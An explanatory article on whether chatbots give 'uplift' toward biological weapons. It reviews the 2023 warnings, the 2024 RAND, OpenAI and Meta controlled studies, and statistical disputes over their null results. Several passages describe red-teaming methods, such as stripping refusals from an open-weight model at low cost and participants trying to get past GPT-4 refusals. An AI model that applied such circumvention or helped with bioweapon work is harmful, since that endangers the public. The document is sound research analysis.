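# Warnings that chatbots could help build biological weapons: their credibility after mixed uplift studies

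## What bioweapon uplift means and how it is measured

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin taken from one, prepared and released to do harm. Attacks with such weapons have been very rare, and specialists usually attribute this partly to the difficulty of making them. In 2023 AI developers and biosecurity researchers began to warn that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could soon make this easier for people with no training in biology. Controlled studies in 2024 found little or uncertain effect, and critics cited them against the warnings. Stronger models and larger trials then reopened the question. Most of the dispute concerns a quantity researchers call uplift.

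### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a language model than with the internet alone. The comparison matters because so much biology is already public. A chatbot that correctly explains a laboratory method gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same explanation with a search engine. Uplift can also be negative. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers with experience of uplift experiments, calls the term a misnomer because people do not always perform better with the AI.

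If 10% of people complete a task with the internet alone and 20% complete it with a model as well, the uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference, or twofold as a ratio. Both figures are correct, but when success is rare, a large ratio can correspond to a small difference. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is also twofold, but it is only 0.1 percentage points, or one extra success per thousand people. In such cases, people tend to quote the ratio to alarm an audience and the difference to calm it.

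Published figures can also be misread. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices (people with little or no laboratory training in biology) answered about 5% of questions correctly without a model and a little over 17% with one, a difference of about 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. The headline number, however, is 4.16, which appears to be a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In the invented example above, the success rate doubles, but the odds ratio would be 2.25.

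### Why help with one step may not change the outcome

An attacker who gets answers from a chatbot still has to plan, obtain material, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it. A failure at any stage ends the attempt or sends the attacker back to an earlier one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early evidence, likewise describes access to biological knowledge as one part of a longer process.

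Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of a chain of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working. The chance that all seven succeed is less than 1% (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.0078). If a chatbot raised the chance of success on two of the steps to 90%, a very large improvement, the chance for the whole chain would rise to about 2.5%. If the person cannot do one of the remaining steps at all, the chance is zero, however good the advice on the others.

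Olvera concludes that an unskilled person without very substantial resources will find the full chain nearly impossible even with a model's help. The calculation supports that for someone who gets one try at each step, but less well for someone patient enough to try again. With two independent tries at every step, each 50% chance becomes 75%, and the chain succeeds about 13% of the time. The steps are also not independent, since someone good at one kind of laboratory work is probably better than average at the next. And a little help at every step can matter as much as a lot of help at a few. Raising all seven steps from 50% to 60% gives the chain a 2.8% chance of success, slightly more than raising two of them to 90%.

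Because every step in the chain must succeed, a large uplift on one task may leave the final outcome almost as unlikely as before. But modest gains on several steps, each too small for an experiment to detect easily, could multiply into a larger one.

### Tacit knowledge

Sceptics of the warnings usually argue that chatbots can give little help with steps that depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey badly. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the George Mason University biodefence scholar gives the example of biologists who remark that their cells look happy. They can see that an experiment is going well but cannot tell a newcomer what to look for, and often they do not realise that they have this knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological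 laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, likewise holds that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge.

The usual evidence is the poor record of past weapons programmes, most of which had far more money than any lone attacker. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) collects spending estimates of about $35 billion for the Soviet Union, $700 million for the United States, $80 million for Iraq and $30 million for South Africa. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds. Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, considers only the American and Soviet programmes successful, and only to a limited extent. She reports that leading specialists at one new Soviet facility needed about five years to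 learn weapons work, even though experienced colleagues from another site trained them. American veterans told her it took them about two decades. Her 2015 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, extends the argument to other programmes and concludes that they rarely achieved the expected results, whatever the investment.

This is good evidence that money and written information are not enough. It is harder to say how much of the failure came from a lack of hands-on skills. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in an earlier article also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, attributes much of it to how programmes organised and managed their work, and to secrecy, which kept colleagues from learning from one another. A chatbot might affect these obstacles differently from a lack of hands-on skills. The programmes also predate language models that could answer questions at every stage of an experiment, so their history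 cannot show what difference such help would have made.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse (2023)* distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. A chatbot may do little to improve the first, the muscle memory of handling instruments, but it might well supply the other two. These are small adjustments to a method that a person could put into words but nobody has bothered to write down, and knowledge that spans several fields, so that no single specialist has all of it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that the whole tacit knowledge barrier is overstated, and that safety assessments that rely on it create a false sense of security. Settling this disagreement requires observing people as they attempt the work, because historical evidence alone is not enough.

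### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers measure what a model adds in four main ways, listed below from the cheapest and least realistic to the most expensive and most realistic.

The simplest method is expert probing, in which a specialist questions a model about dangerous topics and judges how useful the answers would be to an attacker. This is quick and can turn up problems that nobody thought to test for. But it cannot measure uplift without a comparison group, because the same information may be available through a web search. An expert also knows which questions to ask and notices wrong answers, which a novice may not be able to do. Exercises with amateurs can also lack a comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes a 2023 exercise in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, but no group tried the same task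 with the internet alone.

Question benchmarks are fixed sets of problems that testers put to a model and score, usually automatically. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, values them because testers can easily repeat them and use them to compare models. But they test only the model, and a user may fail to get help from a capable model by asking the wrong question or misreading the reply. Paskov and colleagues describe benchmarks on their own as poor predictors of real-world effects. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, complain that developers' reports often omit basic details of method. Readers may then be unable to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or testers who did not try hard to get good answers from it.

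In scored planning exercises, human participants work on the tasks an attacker would face, on paper or at a computer, and experts grade what they produce. The exercise is a red-team study when the participants play attackers and the experts score their plans. The better designs include an internet-only group, which may search the web but not use a language model. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some of the biologists and some of the students had only the internet, while others also had GPT-4.

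These studies rely on randomization, p-values and confidence intervals. Randomization means that participants are assigned at random to work with or without the model, so the groups differ in skill and motivation only by luck. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap between the groups at least as large as the observed one if the model made no difference. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible effects, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated studies.

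If the invented 20% and 10% came from two groups of 100 people, the p-value would fall just under 0.05, the conventional cut-off, and the interval would run from barely above zero to almost 20 points. With two groups of 50, the same percentages would give an interval from about minus 4 to plus 24 points. Researchers would report a null result, meaning that chance could explain the difference, but the study might have lacked statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size.

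Planning exercises don't test whether people can carry out their plans. A plan can score well with graders and still fail in a wet lab, a laboratory where people do biological work by hand. These exercises may also miss real uplift if a model helps little with planning but a good deal with working out why an experiment went wrong.

Randomized laboratory trials are meant to close that gap. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI while they worked in a laboratory over eight weeks. All participants first received four hours of training in using language models. They worked on supplied laptops with email and messaging blocked, so that they couldn't ask friends for help. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters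 that stop dangerous requests, so they probably looked more useful than the public versions would be. A real attacker, with or without AI, might also have the outside help that the trial banned.

Even these trials only approximate a real attempt to build a weapon. Law, treaties and caution rule out having volunteers make weapons, so researchers use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls benign proxy tasks, which are similar but harmless procedures. The volunteers also lack an attacker's motives. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on unstudied routes. Another expected little uplift among people who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same people might do much better after six months of practice. Members of the internet-only group can cheat because chatbots are widely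 available. Participants also inevitably know whether they have a model, so their expectations may affect how they work.

The most awkward limit on laboratory studies is time. They can take months to plan and run, and developers may have released several better models by the time the results appear. Researchers can run a benchmark on a new model within days, but a laboratory trial needs new volunteers. The purpose of a trial is also ambiguous. One interviewee said that people often confuse the question of how well people use today's model now with the question of how well they will use it after a few years of getting used to such tools. The second question matters more for a decision to release the model.

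### From uplift to risk

Even without these flaws, a trial that found a large uplift would not give the probability of an attack. That probability also depends on how many people have the means, how many of them want to cause mass harm, how many would act, and how many the police or a careful supplier would stop. Almost nobody who gains an ability will misuse it. Uplift is one input to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

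Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has tried to estimate how uplift changes the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by an attacker acting alone or in a group of up to five. His model divides people into biologists with doctorates, graduates in science or engineering, and everybody else. For each group, it multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. In the main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a moderately complex virus from about 1% to about 11%, which is an uplift of 10 percentage points, or elevenfold. AI also helps people draw up workable attack plans. If nobody adds safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack then rises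 from 0.15% to about 1%.

In this model, the number of people able to make a virus grows roughly elevenfold but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti assumes are much less likely to try than trained biologists are. The risk estimate therefore depends as much on his assumptions about intent as on the uplift figure, and those assumptions are based on far less data because there have been so few attacks.

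His ranges reflect this. The 90% range for today's yearly risk is 0.02% to 1.4%, so its upper end is above the central estimate for the world with AI help. The range for that second estimate is 0.15% to about 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower central figures, 0.1% today and 0.6% with AI help. Two people could accept the same trial result and still disagree by a factor of ten or more about the risk.

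## What the 2023 warnings claimed

The best-known warnings appeared between June and October 2023, before any of the controlled studies. They came from a group of researchers around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), from Anthropic, which develops Claude, from Anthropic's chief executive in testimony to the US Senate, and from RAND, an American research institute. Only one of these groups came close to claiming that the chatbots of the day could help amateurs build a biological weapon, though it is easy to remember all the warnings that way.

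The warnings mix three kinds of statement: claims about what the systems of 2023 could already do, forecasts of what later systems will be able to do, and conclusions about what governments or developers should do in response. Different evidence counts against each. An experiment with GPT-4 can refute a claim about GPT-4, but it bears on a forecast only indirectly, by showing where the extrapolation should start. Someone can also accept the forecast and reject the policy as too burdensome, or support the policy for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

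### Claims about the models of 2023

The first and boldest claim came in June, in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes the exercise mentioned earlier, in which three small groups of non-scientists in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future had one hour to ask GPT-4 and other chatbots how somebody might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses that specialists also regard as serious threats, pointed to published laboratory methods, and suggested where to find equipment and skilled help. The paper is based on each group's report of what it found.

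Soice and colleagues conclude that chatbots can guide clever students with no technical background through identifying and acquiring known dangerous viruses. They also write that chatbots cannot yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and argue that this is because none of the four viruses is a good candidate. In their view, the main obstacle is a shortage of publicly known viruses that would spread, and any weakness in the chatbots is secondary. This is a lot to conclude from an exercise in which the students only collected information, with no laboratory work and no check on whether they could have used what they found.

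"Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?" acknowledges that its classroom exercise was qualitative and kept no detailed records. The exercise had no internet-only group, and students could use search engines on their own devices, so it is unclear how much the chatbots helped them. The students ran out of time to ask a chatbot to take them through a laboratory method, but the paper argues that this hardly mattered because the published instructions were already so detailed. If that is right, much of the help came from documents that were online before the chatbots were.

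Anthropic's claim was more cautious and harder to check. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) summarises six months of testing, in which unnamed biosecurity specialists spent more than 150 hours questioning the company's model without the monitoring that protects the public version. Longterm Wiki's *AI-Assisted Bioterrorism Is Top Concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, a summary of a Semafor news article, links the two companies' concern to risk assessments by Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy.

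The specialists found that the model gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers rarely in most areas but frequently in some. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who would otherwise have only the internet, and make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today". This is a claim about uplift in the strict sense, but Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, so "small" was an expert judgement and not a measured difference between two groups.

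Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish and briefed officials privately instead. That was a reasonable precaution, but outsiders could not tell which areas worried the specialists, how often the model answered correctly, or whether the same answers could be found with a web search.

In October, a group that included some of the June authors studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, to find out how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The participants spent one to three hours questioning Meta's Llama 2 and a copy without its safeguards. None gathered all the necessary information, although one came very close.

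The researchers then put the missing questions to the altered model themselves and found that it could answer them. They reported that it could cover the easiest route in about half an hour if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. Novices are the least likely to manage that, and the participants lost a good deal of time to invented facts and references.

All but one of the participants found the altered copy much more helpful than the original. This is unsurprising, since they were told to state a malicious purpose openly and the original almost always refused such requests. The comparison shows what the safeguards were blocking, but it can't show uplift because nobody attempted the task with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues anticipate the objection that the information is online anyway. They reply that they never claimed it was unattainable without a model, only that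 models save effort and help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. They add that ease affects behaviour. The reply is plausible, but an internet-only group could have shown how much effort the model saved.

RAND claimed the least. Its interim report the same month, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023), described a red-team study built on fictional attack scenarios. The report found that models could generate concerning text, but it left the effect on a real operation to future research. RAND wrote in its newsletter that it remained to be seen whether the models posed a threat beyond the harmful information already online. TechRound, a technology news site, reported that the final report would examine that question.

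None of these four projects had published results from an internet-only group by the end of October. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn later raised this gap in a critique of the evidence.

### The forecasts

The most quoted forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive. He addressed *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July, a day before Anthropic published its summary of the expert probing. The testimony's few sentences on biology make several separate claims.

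Amodei's written argument begins with the claim that some steps towards causing harm with biology involve knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks and that requires specialised expertise. This treats missing knowledge as the main obstacle. Sceptics who think hands-on skill matters more could accept every later step of the argument and still expect most would-be attackers to fail.

The next claim was that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably", and showed only the first signs of risk. A finding of little or no effect from those models would fit this claim quite well.

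A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected two to three years after the hearing, between July 2025 and July 2026, suggested a "substantial risk" that they would fill in all the missing pieces. This forecast is difficult to score because "substantial risk" has no number attached. If it meant a 20% chance, the predicted ability would fail to appear four times out of five even if the forecaster had judged the odds perfectly, so a miss would be much weaker evidence of poor judgment than if it meant 80%.

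It is also unclear what Amodei was extrapolating. Elsewhere in the testimony, he measures the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training methods. He estimates that the number of chips grows two- to fivefold a year, that their speed doubles every one to two years, and that efficiency doubles every year. Together, these rates imply growth of between 32-fold over two years and 8,000-fold over three. Neither figure measures how many difficult steps in biology a model will be able to explain. The public evidence linking computing power to that ability was Anthropic's remark that its models became more capable in this area as they got larger. The computing trend was fairly well documented in 2023, but only people with access to the unpublished results could see the biological one.

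The same sentence ends with the condition "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Anthropic had already found that changing the training and filtering the model's output reduced harmful answers, and had done both for its public model. The forecast therefore does not describe what an ordinary user would get from a well-protected chatbot in 2026, and a fair test needs models without safeguards. A few years without an attack would not refute the forecast, because it concerns what models can do and because developers might meet the condition. This makes the forecast harder to check, but a warning that prompts people to prevent the harm has served its purpose. Amodei also noted that careful developers could not meet the condition alone, since attackers might steal a model, build one, or adapt an open one.

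Finally, the testimony claims that filling in the missing pieces could greatly widen the range of actors technically able to carry out a large-scale attack. This moves from what models can explain to what people can do, and the evidence on the two could differ. If a model explained every step correctly but novices who used it still failed in a wet lab, the result would support the forecast about the missing pieces and count against the claim about a wider range of attackers. Whether the forecast came true therefore depends partly on which of the two is being judged.

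The forecasts in the MIT-linked papers are even harder to score. Soice and colleagues expected models to make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as somebody credibly identified them. That depends on a discovery in virology, which might come next year or never, so no date would prove them wrong. Gopal and colleagues wrote that sufficiently capable future models would help malicious people cause pandemics unless properly safeguarded. They presented this as something their results demonstrated, but a test of one model from 2023 cannot demonstrate it. The forecast is also almost impossible to disprove, because any model that gives no useful help can be called not "sufficiently capable".

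The more useful part of Gopal and colleagues' reasoning concerns refusals. They asked openly malicious questions to try to imitate a future model that refuses reliably, and showed that third parties could remove such refusals from a released model. The rest of their argument assumes that answers will become more complete and accurate as models improve. They conceded that releasing current models freely arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but predicted that releasing future ones would. That prediction could in principle be proved wrong, but they gave no date for it.

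### The policy conclusions

All the 2023 warnings except RAND's included substantial policy proposals, which do not all depend on the same evidence. Soice and colleagues wanted outside specialists to evaluate any new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous biology papers from training data, which they guessed would mean less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Finally, they proposed that companies screen all synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, and said the importance of such screening had been well known since 2006. Screening would therefore be worthwhile even if chatbots were useless to attackers, whereas removing papers from training data makes sense only if models give attackers some help.

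Amodei asked Congress to protect the supply of advanced chips and AI systems from hostile actors, to require safety tests before release, and to fund research on measurement. He accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. He argued that policy should aim at the technology of two to three years ahead, so his case rests much more on the forecast than on what models could do in 2023. He wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems as well as biology.

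Gopal and colleagues made the most specific proposal. Developers who release a model's weights, or fail to keep them secure, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set threshold that the model helped cause, no matter who misused it. They would also have to carry insurance, an arrangement Gopal and colleagues compare to the liability of nuclear plant owners. Their argument depends on how cheaply others can undo a developer's safeguards. They put the cost of making an altered copy at $200, compared with roughly $3 million to $6 million to train the original model.

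This proposal depends less on the forecast than the paper's alarming tone suggests. Insurers would base premiums on a model's tested abilities and charge nothing for a model with no feasible path to catastrophe, so developers would pay little if dangerous abilities never arrived. The harder problem is that insurers would have to price an event that has never happened, using tests that barely existed in 2023.

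The table lists the claims separately, and its last column gives the kind of result that would have weakened each one, whether or not anyone had looked for it yet.

| Author | Kind of claim | Horizon | Condition | Evidence offered | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Current models: chatbots can guide non-scientists to known dangerous viruses | June 2023 | None | Reports from three groups after one hour | Similar groups getting as far with the internet alone |
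| Soice and colleagues | Forecast: pandemic-class agents become widely accessible | No date | Scientists identify a credible agent | Inference from the same exercise | Novices with a capable model still failing at the laboratory work |
| Soice and colleagues | Policy: test models, remove papers from training data, screen DNA | Immediate | None | The exercise, plus older arguments for screening | Signs that the measures barely hinder an attacker |
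| Anthropic | Current models: small uplift over the internet | July 2023 | No safeguards | Over 150 hours of unpublished expert probing | A large, well-run comparison that found no uplift, or a large one |
| Amodei | Forecast: substantial risk that models fill in all the missing steps | Two to three years | No appropriate guardrails | Extrapolation from the unpublished results | Unsafeguarded models of 2025–26 still missing important steps |
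| Amodei | Policy: secure supply chains, mandatory tests, research on measurement | Act before the risk arrives | None | The forecast, plus risks outside biology | Tests that miss dangerous abilities or cost more than they prevent |
| Gopal and colleagues | Current models: an open model without safeguards gives much of the key information | October 2023 | User can spot errors | 17 participants, one to three hours | An internet-only group doing equally well |
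| Gopal and colleagues | Forecast: released weights will spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents | No date | Models become capable enough | Removal of safeguards, plus expected progress | Safeguards that survive modification, or much stronger models that add little |
| Gopal and colleagues | Policy: liability and insurance for releasing weights | Before more capable releases | Damage above a threshold | The ease of removing safeguards | Benefits of open release that outweigh the expected harm |
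| Mouton and colleagues | Current models: they can generate concerning text | October 2023 | None | Red-team scenarios | Very little, since they left the effect on real operations open |

### How conditions and horizons disappeared

Amodei's written testimony to the Senate put the most severe biological dangers two to three years away. The timeline was already shorter when the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, shows that he told the audience several witnesses had put these dangers two years away, and that the time might be shorter.

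Amodei shortened the warning in his spoken remarks. He kept "incompletely and unreliably" and the two-to-three-year horizon but left out the condition that guardrails would be absent, though he went on to mention Anthropic's own safeguards. He also made the outcome sound more definite. He had written that models that filled in the missing pieces "could" widen the range of people with the technical capability for an attack, but in his remarks he spoke of the models "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

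News reports left out more. Bartz's Reuters article, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, quotes Amodei's statement that current tools could fill in some of the steps, but ends the quotation just before "incompletely and unreliably". It leaves out the number of years in his forecast and the condition attached to it. It also joins the end of the forecast to his next sentence, about a grave threat to national security, dropping the words "substantial risk". The article does report that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon and that Amodei called the risk medium-term, so readers could tell that this was a forecast, but not when he expected it to come true.

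Other coverage made the forecast sound more certain or more imminent. The Washington Times (2023) opened its report by warning that new AI tools "will fuel" the spread of bioweapons, whereas Amodei had spoken of a risk. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* said this could happen "in as little as two years", which fairly describes the early end of his two-to-three-year range. The website nft now later wrote that he was worried about "a mere two-year timeframe", omitting the third year.

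*AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023), a short Fox News story, reported the warning accurately. Its headline omits the hedge and the time frame, but its text includes both. The story does not mention the condition about guardrails, which a reporter working from the spoken remarks would not have heard.

In his written statement, Amodei had already described 2023 models as unreliable, and his forecast was for 2025 at the earliest. Someone who knew only the Reuters quotation, which omitted these points, could reasonably take a null result with a 2023 model as refuting him.

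## The 2024 studies and what their null results could show

Three studies in 2024 included a comparison group that had only the internet, which the 2023 warnings had lacked. RAND and OpenAI published theirs in January, and Meta included one in its July paper on the Llama 3 models. All three reported no statistically significant uplift. Meta published no scores, and the RAND and OpenAI results pointed in different directions. At RAND, teams with a model did slightly worse on average than teams without one. At OpenAI, people with a model did better, and the biologists among them scored nearly a point higher out of ten than biologists without one.

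### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton and colleagues gave teams of researchers seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an operational plan for a biological attack. Twelve teams of three formed the main comparison. The suggested make-up was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Each team played one of four fictional attackers: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. Three teams played each attacker. All three had the internet, and two also had a language model, one using what the report calls LLM A and the other LLM B. In total, four teams had only the internet and eight also had a model.

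RAND's report deliberately leaves the two models unnamed and says only that they date from the summer of 2023. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe the study as a test of GPT-4, but the report does not confirm this. Both models had their normal safeguards on.

Eight specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. They scored each plan independently, met to discuss their disagreements, and then scored it again. RAND calculated a viability score by multiplying the biological and operational scores and taking the square root, so an uneven plan scored lower than a balanced one with the same average. A plan with 3 on both gets a 3, while a plan with 5 on one and 1 on the other gets about 2.2.

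These are the viability scores of all twelve teams:

| | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams (p = 0.87), and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). The eight teams with either LLM scored 0.22 points lower overall (p = 0.64). Scores varied far more within each group than the averages did between groups, and Mouton and colleagues conclude that the make-up of a team probably mattered much more than whether it had an LLM.

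Three extra teams support that reading. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, which made them the closest match to the untrained attackers in the 2023 warnings. Even with a model, they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15 teams. There was no comparable internet-only team, so the model's effect on their scores is unknown. The third extra team, made up of people skilled at getting around safeguards, got the highest score, 5.24. Judging by its chat logs, it scored well because it read the scientific literature carefully, and the model helped little. Its score is also slightly inflated, because only four specialists judged the plan and they skipped the discussion round, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

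No plan reached 7, the lowest score RAND calls satisfactory. This result bears more directly than the comparison of averages on whether anyone with a model could write a workable plan, but only 11 of the teams had a model. Zero successes in 11 attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about 24%.

LLM A refused many detailed questions, especially about biology, and its users went back to ordinary web searches. LLM B answered more willingly, but its users spent time checking its answers. One LLM B team said the model might even have slowed its work. The study therefore measures how much two chatbots with safeguards helped fairly well-qualified people. The report notes that it did not examine modified models or models without guardrails.

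Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack lies beyond the "capability frontier" of the 2023 models, the range of tasks with which the models can really help. They add that they did not measure how far beyond it lies, so the next generation of models might or might not be capable enough. The twelve scores alone don't establish that conclusion, but the chat logs give it some separate support, because the researchers found no answer in them that gave a team critical information it could not have found online. The researchers also write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND was less careful in its press release. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the release's statement that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and calls this a possible overstatement because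 the study looked only at planning.

### OpenAI's test of biologists and students

OpenAI tested individuals over hours, whereas RAND's study had lasted weeks. Its 50 biologists and 50 students each worked through five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an approach to releasing an agent. They had up to five hours, and the typical participant finished in about three. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and based each one on a different agent and process, so that nobody would come away with a complete method. The graders did not know which answers came from participants with access to a model.

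The biologists and the students used different versions of GPT-4. The students had the standard model, and some of them spent a lot of time trying to get past its refusals. The biologists had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, which OpenAI kept from the students for security reasons. Because the two groups differed in both expertise and safeguards, the results can't show which difference explains why the biologists gained more.

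In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more from the model than students did. Biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher on average for accuracy than biologists without it, on a ten-point scale that measured whether an answer included all the key steps. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. Completeness, which measured whether the answer also had the practical details needed to carry out those steps, was 0.82 points higher with the model for biologists and 0.41 points higher for students. OpenAI found no clear effect on the originality of the answers, the time people took or how difficult they found the tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

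Part of the gain in completeness may also reflect how much text people handed in, since chatbots write long answers, while a person working from web pages may find a detail and not write it down. On the accuracy scale, somebody who missed an early step got no credit for getting later steps in that part of the answer right. This makes sense if the aim is to measure whether a plan would work, but as Walsh points out, a participant with one early mistake could score nearly the same as one who knew nothing.

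OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, a level it treated as a reason for concern. On almost every task, more people reached that level with the model than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

The report lists many of its own limits. The models could not browse the web or run data analysis. The students were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. With 100 participants split into four groups, the study could detect only very large effects, so OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" is too strong. The best estimate for biologists is 0.88 points, but the true effect could plausibly be larger or smaller.

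### Meta's test of Llama 3

Meta described its test in a few paragraphs of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper for its new open-weight models. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet. The others also had Llama 3, equipped with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. These teams had more help than OpenAI's participants. The test was also closer to the scenario in the 2023 warnings because it included people without training.

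Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, and the chances of avoiding detection and succeeding, and went through rounds of discussion much as RAND's judges had. Meta reports no significant uplift, either overall or when it looked separately at the two sizes of model or the two kinds of weapon. The separate null results add little, because splitting the data makes each group smaller and real effects easier to miss.

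Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing chemical or biological attacks. The paper says that a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs) in a preliminary study confirmed that the sample was large enough. But it doesn't give the effect size the analysis assumed, the number of teams or their scores, so it is hard to know how much weight Meta's conclusion deserves. The paper does report that 62 volunteers took part in a similar test of help with cyberattacks.

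The paper also leaves open whether the Llama 3 model participants used would refuse dangerous requests. This matters a great deal for an open-weight model because others can cheaply remove the refusals after release, as Gopal and colleagues had shown with Llama 2. If the participants' version did refuse, the test is weak evidence about the version a determined attacker would use.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

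A footnote in OpenAI's report drew more argument than anything in the main text. It says the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if the researchers had looked only at that measure, and so had not needed to adjust for multiple comparisons.

The adjustment guards against false positives. At the conventional cut-off of 0.05, a test of something that has no effect still gives a "significant" result about one time in 20. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, which allows 50 separate comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference to any of them, about two or three would still come out significant by luck, and if the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. OpenAI does not state how many tests it counted,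 but 50 would lower the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.001.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used this correction. Researchers need it, he wrote, when they test many unrelated ideas and report whichever one happens to work. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether people with a language model give more accurate answers, and could have answered it with one test. He also noted that 9 of the 10 accuracy comparisons (five tasks for biologists and five for students) favoured the people with the model. The correction does not account for this pattern because it tests each comparison separately against the stricter cut-off. Marcus thought the mistake was probably innocent but that the reassuring summary was unjustified.

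His main point is sound, I-know-it-when-I-see-it patterns aside, because the comparisons were never 50 unrelated guesses.

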